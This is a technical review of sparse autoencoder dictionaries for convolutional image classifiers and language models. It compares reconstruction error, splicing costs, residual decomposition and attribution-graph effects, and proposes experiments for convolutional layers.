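Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, tested a TopK dictionary. They trained it on the final activations before pooling, in networks fine-tuned on Caltech-101, a dataset of object photographs. They then predicted each class score as a weighted sum of latent activations. If each latent's weight is the product of its direction and the class weights, the result is the same as a splice, apart from a constant. They compared the predicted probabilities with those of the intact network:

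| Network | Same top class | Share of probability that moved between classes |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 99.2% | 19.5% |
| InceptionV3 | 72.0% | 22.6% |
| VGG11 | 62.4% | 56.7% |

ResNet-50 nearly always keeps its top class, but about a fifth of the probability moves to other classes. InceptionV3 has a similar shift but changes its top class far more often. Agreement on the top class can be a weak test. When Kumar and Ahuja kept the exact class directions of a ResNet-50 but gave them random strengths, the top class still matched in 97.5 percent of cases, even though 86 percent of the probability had moved.

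The experiment allowed each method only five concepts per class, to keep the explanations short enough for people to follow, so some of the error comes from the small size of the dictionary. Adding concepts helped the SAE at first, but its results then fluctuated. These figures are the closest available to a test of splicing a sparse dictionary into a convolutional classifier, but they don't show what a dictionary of 8,000 latents would lose.

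### Suppressing latents in the aircraft network

To test individual latents, Sharma ran a ConvNeXt-T on reconstructions from a dictionary of that size, the one with an explained variance of 0.9978. Sharma chose eight latents that respond to recognisable aircraft parts. For each one, Sharma took the 50 test patches on which it was strongest, encoded the activations, set the latent to zero, decoded the result and ran the rest of the network. Sharma did this either at the single position where the latent was strongest or at all 49 positions.

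For comparison, Sharma also blurred parts of the original images. The margin in the table is how far the correct class scores above the highest-scoring wrong class.

| Intervention | Drop in correct class's score | Drop in margin | Changed predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress the latent at one position | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0% |
| Suppress the latent at all 49 positions | 0.098 | 0.113 | 0% |
| Blur the patch at that position | 0.478 | 0.623 | 1.5% |
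| Blur a 3 by 3 block around it | 4.503 | 4.909 | 22.0% |
| Blur a random 3 by 3 block | 1.074 | 1.106 | 4.5% |

Suppressing a random latent changed the score and margin by at most 0.001 on average, so the chosen latents affect the classification, but only slightly. The largest effect came from a latent for wings and engines, whose 50 strongest patches all showed Boeing 747s. Suppressing it everywhere lowered the correct class's score by 0.237.

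Suppressing a latent at every position had about 15 times the effect of suppressing it only at its strongest position. If the class score responded linearly, the ratio would be 1 for a latent that fires at a single position and 49 for one that fires equally everywhere. These latents therefore seem to be active over a large part of the feature map. If the dictionary underestimates such a latent wherever it fires, the errors will have the same sign at many positions, and pooling won't cancel them.

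Blurring one patch lowered the score by almost 70 times as much as suppressing the chosen latent there, even though blurring only partly reduced that latent's activation. Most of the patch's contribution must therefore come from something else. Sharma suggests that the evidence is spread over several latents and positions, which is plausible given the dictionary's weak sparsity penalty. Blurring also affects the activation vectors at neighbouring positions, because their receptive fields overlap the patch. But these results can't rule out that some of the evidence is in the residual.

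Sharma ran baselines that encoded and decoded the activations without suppressing anything, and measured the effect of suppression relative to them. This correctly separates the effect of a latent from the effect of the reconstruction. However, the results tables don't report how much reconstruction alone changed the score (the splice cost), which these baselines could show. A drop of 0.098 from suppression would be a clear effect if reconstruction alone changed the score by 0.01, but a minor one if it changed the score by 0.5.

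The high explained variance suggests that dropping the residual would hurt performance only slightly. The typical residual is about 4.7 percent as long as a typical centred activation vector (√0.0022), and pooling can only reduce its average size. The effect could still be noticeable if the residuals lie along the directions that separate similar aircraft. Comparing the baselines for one position and for all 49 would also show how the errors combine. Reconstructing every position should change the pooled vector about 7 times as much as reconstructing one if the errors are independent, and 49 times as much if they are identical.

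### New classifiers trained on latents

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, trained SAEs on the final embeddings of three networks, which have a single vector per image. To measure classification accuracy, they trained a new linear classifier on the latent activations and another on the original embedding for comparison.

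| Network | Accuracy from embedding | Accuracy from latents |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 80.14% | 78.28% |
| DINOv2 | 83.23% | 83.84% |
| CLIP | 79.67% | 81.85% |

The ResNet, the only convolutional network of the three, was also the only one that did worse on ImageNet. It did worse on all four test sets of unusual images too, including sketches, where accuracy fell from 28.75 to 25.37 percent. Olson and colleagues attribute this to the ResNet's having been trained only on ImageNet, which makes its features less general. When they removed the sparsity penalty, the latents performed about as well as the original embeddings, so the penalty is a likely cause of both the gains and the losses.

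This experiment used a probe, which discards the network's class weights and learns new ones for the latents. A splice would instead apply the original weights to the reconstruction, testing whether the rest of the network can use it. Because the reconstruction is a linear function of the latents, the probe could reproduce anything the original class weights compute from the reconstruction. It can also use the latents in ways the network never does, and here it had eight times as many inputs as the classifier on the embedding.

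DINOv2's residual may therefore still matter despite the gain, because the latents may just be easier to classify. The drop for ResNet is stronger evidence that the dictionary discarded or distorted something useful, because the new classifier had more freedom and still did worse. That evidence isn't conclusive, since both classifiers used the same training settings, which may have suited one kind of input better. Neither result can show how errors combine across a feature map, because the SAE works on one vector per image.

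Probe results also show that explained variance can be a misleading measure of how useful a dictionary's latents are. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) compares dictionaries for a medical image model, BiomedParse, and a general-purpose one, DINOv3. Explained variance was 89 to 94 percent for BiomedParse and 65 to 84 percent for DINOv3, yet the best DINOv3 latents kept 93.0 percent of the original embedding's performance, compared with 90.2 percent for BiomedParse. With random weights, explained variance reached 91.5 percent, but the latents were far less useful for classification.

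### Action latents in a Sokoban network

The relevant information is easier to identify in a network that plays a game. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a grid until each one is on a target. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied a convolutional network with three recurrent layers, each with 32 channels at every square of a 10 by 10 grid. They trained TopK dictionaries on individual squares, with 4 to 16 active latents and 16 to 64 latents per channel. They then selected dictionaries that explained more than 90 percent of the variance and had latents they could interpret.

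Some latents predicted the player's next move. Taufeeque and colleagues compared them with single channels using the F1 score, which combines precision (how often a detector is right when it fires) with recall (the share of true cases it detects). The latents scored 5.9 percent lower than the channels on average. For moves to the left, the latent scored 76.2 and the best channel 85.1. The latent had higher precision but detected only 63.2 percent of the moves, compared with 84.6 percent for the channel.

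The dictionaries did better on other properties. A latent for target squares scored 98.0, almost the same as the 97.8 of a single channel. But for every interpretable latent Taufeeque and colleagues found, a single channel represented the same property about as well or better. Linear classifiers trained on all the channels also predicted moves no better than single channels did. For these properties, the network seems to have little superposition for a dictionary to undo.

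The missing information about moves could be in the residual, which may hold almost 10 percent of the variance, or in other latents. For example, a separate latent might fire when the player pushes a box to the left, which would be feature absorption. Training one linear classifier on the reconstruction and another on the residual would help distinguish these explanations. If the classifier trained on the reconstruction predicts left moves as well as one trained on the original channels, the information is still in the dictionary but spread over several latents.

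Taufeeque and colleagues don't report how well the network plays when it runs on reconstructions. That would be a demanding test, because the network feeds its last layer's output back into its first layer and repeats the three layers three times per move. An error in one pass carries into the next, so the effect of a small residual could grow over a game. The result would also be easy to understand, since it would be the share of puzzles solved.

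### Intermediate layers

No published work appears to report the loss after replacing the activations of an intermediate layer in a convolutional classifier with a sparse dictionary's reconstructions. Kumar and Ahuja leave intermediate layers to future work because their measure requires a linear path to the class scores. Together, the two InceptionV1 papers describe latents in at most eleven layers or branches, but neither measures how well the network classifies images from the reconstructions.

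The question is therefore only partly answered at the final layer, and not at all for the layers with the curve and animal latents. At the final layer, a small dictionary can preserve nearly all of ResNet-50's top predictions while moving a fifth of the probability between classes, and it does much worse on two other networks. Those results don't carry over to earlier layers, where errors pass through many more nonlinear steps. A ReLU removes an error if the channel stays below zero, and max pooling discards errors at positions that don't have the largest value. But an error that switches a channel on, or changes which position has the largest value, can send later layers a signal that didn't come from the image.

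Splicing in Gorton's or Bozoukov's dictionaries would take little more than a run through the ImageNet validation images. The result would need careful interpretation, because a full splice also replaces the background, which both training samples under-represent. For Bozoukov's dictionaries, comparing a splice at only the ten positions with the longest vectors with a splice at all 196 would show whether a high loss comes from the objects the dictionary was trained to reconstruct or from background that was rare in its training sample.

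## How language-model dictionaries compare

Language-model researchers have run the intermediate-layer splices that are missing for convolutional classifiers, and some have directly studied the residual, the part of the activation that a dictionary fails to explain. The fullest study is *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024), which tests how much of this "dark matter" follows a simple rule and how much each part affects the model's predictions.

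### Predicting the residual

Engels and colleagues used published dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens and dropped the first 200 positions of each, which are easier to reconstruct. This left about 247,000 activation vectors. On 150,000 of them, they fitted a linear map from the activation to the residual,

$$r \approx Bx + b$$

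and they tested it on the remaining 97,000. A second regression predicted only the residual's squared length.

The map explained 15 to 72 percent of the residual, with lower figures for wider dictionaries and higher L0. The residual's squared length was easier to predict, with 70 to 95 percent of its variance explained, though the layer-by-layer results fell below this range in the first and last few layers. Simpler predictors, such as the activation's length or the model's loss on that token, did much worse.

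Shi and colleagues point out that the figures for the vector are averages over channels, so they aren't shares of the whole residual. Suppose the residual has a variance of 9 in one channel and 1 in another, and the map explains 90 percent of the first and 10 percent of the second. The average is 50 percent, but the map explains 82 percent of the total variance.

Missing features would make both the residual and its squared length linearly predictable from the activation x. If a dictionary reconstructs everything except a feature along the unit vector u, which is orthogonal to all its latents, the residual is (u · x)u, an exact linear function of x. If the dictionary misses two such features, along orthogonal unit vectors u and v, with strengths 2 and 3 whenever they are present, the squared length of the residual is 4, 9 or 13, depending on which are present. This equals 2(u · x) + 3(v ·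 x), which is also linear in x.

A residual that can be predicted from the activation doesn't prove that the dictionary is missing features. PCA with ten components also leaves a residual that is a linear function of the centred activation, whatever the other dimensions contain. Shrinkage could also make the residual predictable, because it makes the residual point along the activation. Engels and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between the predicted residual and the activation was only about 0.5, so shrinkage can't be the whole explanation.

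### The linear and nonlinear parts

The regression divides the residual into a linear part, Bx + b, and a nonlinear part, which is everything the map fails to predict. The nonlinear part has its own FVU:

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{nonlinear} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}-(Bx+b)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\bar{x}\|^2}$$

In the middle layers of both Gemma models, this quantity stayed roughly constant as dictionaries became wider at a fixed L0. In other layers it fell somewhat with width, and allowing more active latents also reduced it.

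For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Shi and colleagues quote the fitted curve for the total FVU of a dictionary with n latents:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = 0.186 + 2.708\,n^{-0.317}$$

This gives 0.31 for 16,384 latents and 0.22 for about a million, and it never falls below 0.186. At 16,384 latents, the linear and nonlinear parts are about equal, so each is roughly 0.16. If the nonlinear part stays at that level, a wider dictionary can reduce only the linear part. The limit of 0.186 is an extrapolation, though, and a different training method might get below it.

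Larger dictionaries also mostly fail on the same tokens as smaller ones. Engels and colleagues could predict a large dictionary's squared error on each token quite well by multiplying a smaller dictionary's error on that token by a single number. The prediction became less accurate as the difference in size grew.

To explain these results, they suppose that an activation is a sparse sum of features plus a dense component that no small set of directions can represent. If the dictionary has learned the m most common features, the residual is

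$$r = \sum_{i>m} w_i y_i + \text{dense}(x) + \sum_{i\le m}\left(w_i y_i-\hat{w}_i\hat{y}_i\right)$$

Here w_i and y_i are the true strength and direction of feature i, and the hats mark the dictionary's estimates. The first sum contains the missing features, and the last contains errors in the learned features. Engels and colleagues suggest that the missing features and the dense component make up most of the linear part, while errors in learned features make up most of the nonlinear part.

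The method was tested on artificial activations made from a dictionary's own reconstructions, so every feature was known. Some latents were hidden, and noise was added to the activations to imitate the dense component and to the reconstructions to imitate errors in learned features. The method's estimates of the two amounts of noise had correlations of 0.98 and 0.90 with the true amounts. But when the activations were built from random directions instead, the method failed even without noise. It therefore depends on how a network's features are arranged, and would need to be tested separately on a convolutional layer.

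New dictionaries trained on each part left 59% of the variance unexplained in the nonlinear part and 54% in the linear part. Latents from the linear part also scored about 5 percentage points higher on an automated interpretability test. These results fit the explanation, but the differences are small. If the linear part consisted mostly of features the original dictionary missed, we might expect a new dictionary to reconstruct much more of it.

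Engels and colleagues also kept the directions fixed and chose the coefficients with gradient pursuit, an iterative search, instead of a single pass through the encoder. Total FVU fell by 3 to 5 percent, but the nonlinear part barely changed. The encoder's choice of coefficients is therefore probably not the main source of the nonlinear part, and the directions themselves or the limit on active latents may matter more.

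Both parts of the reconstruction error affect the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues added one part back to the reconstruction before splicing it into the model, the loss improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part, perhaps slightly more for the linear part. A dictionary that recovered every linearly predictable feature would therefore still damage the model's predictions.

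### The choice of random error

The residual could have a proportional effect and still be unusually important for its size. Early experiments on GPT-2 small suggested that it is, because replacing an activation with its reconstruction changed the predictions much more than adding a random error of the same length as the residual.

*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) reproduced this result but disputed the comparison. The random errors were equally likely to point in any direction, whereas real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. A model may be insensitive to changes in directions where its activations rarely vary. Lee and Heimersheim therefore replaced the random errors with the difference between two random vectors that had the same mean and covariance as real activations or, in another version, the difference between two real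 activations from elsewhere in the text.

Over about 2 million tokens, these errors changed the predictions about as much as the reconstructions did. The effects were nearly equal at layer 6, but the match varied considerably between layers. Engels and colleagues cite this work as showing that the difference disappears, which is too strong a claim for the layers where the match is poor.

The residual has more effect than an error in an arbitrary direction, but on average about as much as ordinary variation of the same size. This makes the early result less alarming, but an error that changes an activation as much as mixing in material from unrelated text can still do a lot of damage.

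The effect of an error on the model's predictions may not grow steadily with the error's size. Lee and Heimersheim found that small errors typically changed the predictions very little, and that the effect grew more steeply once the error passed a certain length. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, built artificial activations from latents. Even when these activations matched statistical and geometric properties of real combinations of latents, they lacked the flat region around real activations, where small changes have little effect. Real activations therefore seem to have structure that a list of active latents doesn't capture.

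### Splicing costs in large models

In the best-known splicing experiment, from 2024, Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary on 40 billion tokens, using activations from a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. When they replaced that layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions, GPT-4's performance fell to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

Their scaling formula suggests that extra width would help only so much. For a TopK dictionary with k active latents, the part of the error that remains at infinite width is

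$$e^{-1.32}\,k^{-0.085}$$

The error that would remain however wide the dictionary became is about 0.20 at k = 32 and 0.18 at k = 128, as a fraction of the error of always guessing the mean. For 16 million latents and k = 32, the full formula gives an error of about 0.30, so widening the dictionary further could remove only about a third of it.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Each explained at least 65 percent of the variance with an average of fewer than 300 latents active per token. Even the largest dictionary lacked some concepts that the model knew. Claude could name every London borough, but the dictionary had latents for only about 60 percent of them.

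In language models too, the directions with the most variance are not always the most important. Shi and colleagues describe work by Braun and colleagues on a direction that had the highest variance at one site in the model but no effect on its output after the first token. An ordinary dictionary used 593 latents for this direction, while one trained to preserve the model's output used two.

They also describe an experiment on vectors that represent concepts in a language model. One component held 6 to 7 percent of a typical vector's variance. Swapping it for another concept's corresponding component put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials, while swapping the rest of the vector did so in 5 percent. The experiment didn't test whether dictionaries reconstruct the small component.

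### Training on one subject

If missing features cause much of the linear part, a dictionary that covers fewer subjects should leave less of it. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) tested this in *Resurrecting the Salmon*. They trained dictionaries on layer 20 activations from Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using about 195,000 medical questions and answers, and compared them with the general-purpose Gemma Scope dictionaries.

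The medical dictionaries explained about 15 to 20 percent more of the variance than the general dictionaries at every L0 and recovered more of the loss when spliced in. A linear map also predicted less of their residual, which suggests they had learned features the general dictionaries missed.

O'Neill and colleagues describe the remaining nonlinear part as smaller too, but they report a higher nonlinear FVU than for Gemma Scope. Since this measure is a fraction of the activations' variance, a higher value on the same data means a larger nonlinear part. Total FVU could still fall if the linear part shrank enough, for example from 0.35 to 0.18 while the nonlinear part rose from 0.15 to 0.16. They also raised L0 along with width for Gemma 2 9B, so the results don't show how width alone affects either part.

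Sharma's aircraft dictionary is a convolutional counterpart to the medical one, but Sharma also fine-tuned the network on aircraft, whereas the medical study left Gemma unchanged. Training two dictionaries on the same network, one with all of ImageNet and the other with only its dog photographs, would isolate the effect of the narrower data.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how the latents in one layer affect those in later layers. The latents don't account for the whole activation, so many graphs include error nodes for the residual. Shi and colleagues report that in an 18-layer language model, using a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million latents, paths through error nodes accounted for 39 percent of the influence from input to output, weighted by strength. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the figure was 63 percent.

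*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) reports another problem with attribution graphs for TopK dictionaries. These graphs usually rely on the assumption that the same latents stay active after an intervention. However, in five pairs of public dictionaries for small Pythia language models, setting one latent to zero changed which latents were active in the next layer in 74 to 89 percent of cases.

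An example shows why this involves the residual. Suppose k = 1 and an activation is d₁ + 0.99d₂, where d₁ and d₂ are orthogonal unit directions. The dictionary activates the first latent, leaving a residual of 0.99d₂. If an intervention adds 0.02d₂, the second latent becomes larger and replaces the first. The reconstruction changes from d₁ to 1.01d₂, a distance of about 1.42, although the activation moved by only 0.02. The residual changes from 0.99d₂ to d₁, which cancels almost all of the jump.

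The paper's improved graph predicts which latents will switch on or off. For one Pythia-70M pair, it cut the median error in the predicted coefficients from 0.739 to 0.121, where 1 is the error of predicting no change. But those coefficients gave worse predictions of the model's choice between verb forms, with an average error of 0.285, compared with 0.146 for the usual graph and 0.237 for predicting no change. The test kept the residual from before the intervention, so nothing cancelled the jumps that occur when latents switch on or off.

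The output test covers one task and one pair of dictionaries, but the same jumps should occur in TopK dictionaries for convolutional networks, such as Bozoukov's for InceptionV1. Gorton's L1 dictionaries should be less affected. Latents that switched on or off accounted for 5 percent of the squared change in coefficients in a pair of Pythia dictionaries with a ReLU encoder, compared with 73 to 84 percent in the TopK pairs.

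### The measurements side by side

The table compares some of the best-documented dictionaries for language models with those for convolutional networks. A blank cell means no figure is available.

| Study and network | Latents | Training vectors | L0 | Explained variance | Dead latents | Result of splicing | Residual decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues, Claude 3 Sonnet | 34 million | | under 300 | at least 65% | 65% | | |
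| Gao and colleagues, GPT-4 | 16 million | 40 billion | | | 7% | loss of a model with a tenth of the training compute | |
| Engels and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 16,384 | | about 60 | about 69% | | loss rises in proportion to each part's size | about half linear |
| O'Neill and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B, medical text | 16,384 to 1 million | 49 million | 20 to 650 | higher than Gemma Scope | | more loss recovered than Gemma Scope | less linear than Gemma Scope |
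| Gorton, InceptionV1, 5×5 branch of mixed3b | 768 | 5 billion, with repeats | | | | | |
| Bozoukov, InceptionV1, mixed4a to mixed4e | 16 per channel | 1 billion, with repeats | 32 | | | | |
| Fel and colleagues, ConvNeXt, final map | 10,240 | 3 billion, with repeats | several levels | curves only | | | |
| Sharma, ConvNeXt-T, final map | 8,192 | | | 99.78% | | | |
| Kumar and Ahuja, ResNet-50, final map | 5 concepts per class | | | | | 19.5% of probability moves between classes | |

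The convolutional rows have the most empty cells in the columns that describe the residual's effect. Even the explained variances are hard to compare. Sharma's figure is much higher than the one for a Gemma dictionary only twice as wide, but it is hard to interpret without an L0. Preprocessing also differs, since Gao and colleagues scale every activation vector to the same length and Sharma doesn't.

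The Claude dictionary has about 4,000 times as many latents as Sharma's and 44,000 times as many as Gorton's for mixed3b, so a small convolutional dictionary with a large residual might just need more latents. The Gemma and Pythia dictionaries are much closer in size to the convolutional ones and would make a fairer comparison.

The networks' training also matters. Shi and colleagues mention work by Gorton and Lewis in which versions of ResNet-18 that better resisted adversarial attacks had lower reconstruction error at the same sparsity. Since reconstruction error can differ between networks with the same architecture, a gap between one language model and one image classifier isn't necessarily due to the difference between text and images.

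Vectors from different positions in a feature map are also not fully independent, and a large sample of them can come from few images. With 14 by 14 maps, 247,000 vectors would come from only about 1,260 images. Splitting the vectors at random into training and test sets would put near-copies in both and make the residual seem more predictable than it is. Tokens in the same passage are related too, but each usually adds a new word.

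Activations in InceptionV1 and ResNet-50 are also never negative, but their reconstructions can be. Setting a reconstruction's negative values to zero brings it closer to the original and may change how much of the residual is linear. The Gemma dictionaries reconstruct activations that can be positive or negative.

Finally, InceptionV1 has no residual stream, which in Gemma makes an error in the activations available to every later layer. In InceptionV1, the next module transforms the error before any later module receives it, so the same FVU could affect the two networks' outputs very differently. ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt have residual connections, so they would be better comparisons for a language model.

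### Decomposing a convolutional residual

Nobody appears to have done a decomposition like this for a convolutional network, but the calculation is straightforward. For mixed4c in InceptionV1, which has 512 channels and a 14 by 14 map, 10,000 images would give almost 2 million activation vectors. That would be plenty of data for the regression, which would have 513 unknowns for each channel of the residual. The split between training and test sets should keep all positions from one image together.

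After fitting the map, researchers should report both the share of the residual's total variance that it explains and the average share over channels. Separate results for borders, background and objects would show whether one kind of position dominates. For an L1 dictionary, they should recompute the active coefficients by least squares before fitting the map, so that shrinkage doesn't count as either part of the residual. Repeating the test at several widths with the same L0 would show whether the nonlinear part stays constant, as it does in Gemma's middle layers.

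The splicing test would compare the classifier's loss for the reconstruction alone, the reconstruction plus the linear part, and the reconstruction plus the nonlinear part. A fourth run would add a random error to the original activations. Following Lee and Heimersheim, this error could be the difference between the feature maps of two other images, with the vector at each position rescaled to the residual's length there.

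Feature maps also allow a test with no close equivalent in the language-model work. Researchers could predict the residual at one position from its eight neighbours as well as its own activation vector. If the neighbours improved the prediction on new images, the dictionary's errors would depend partly on the surrounding pattern, and a dictionary covering several positions might reduce them.
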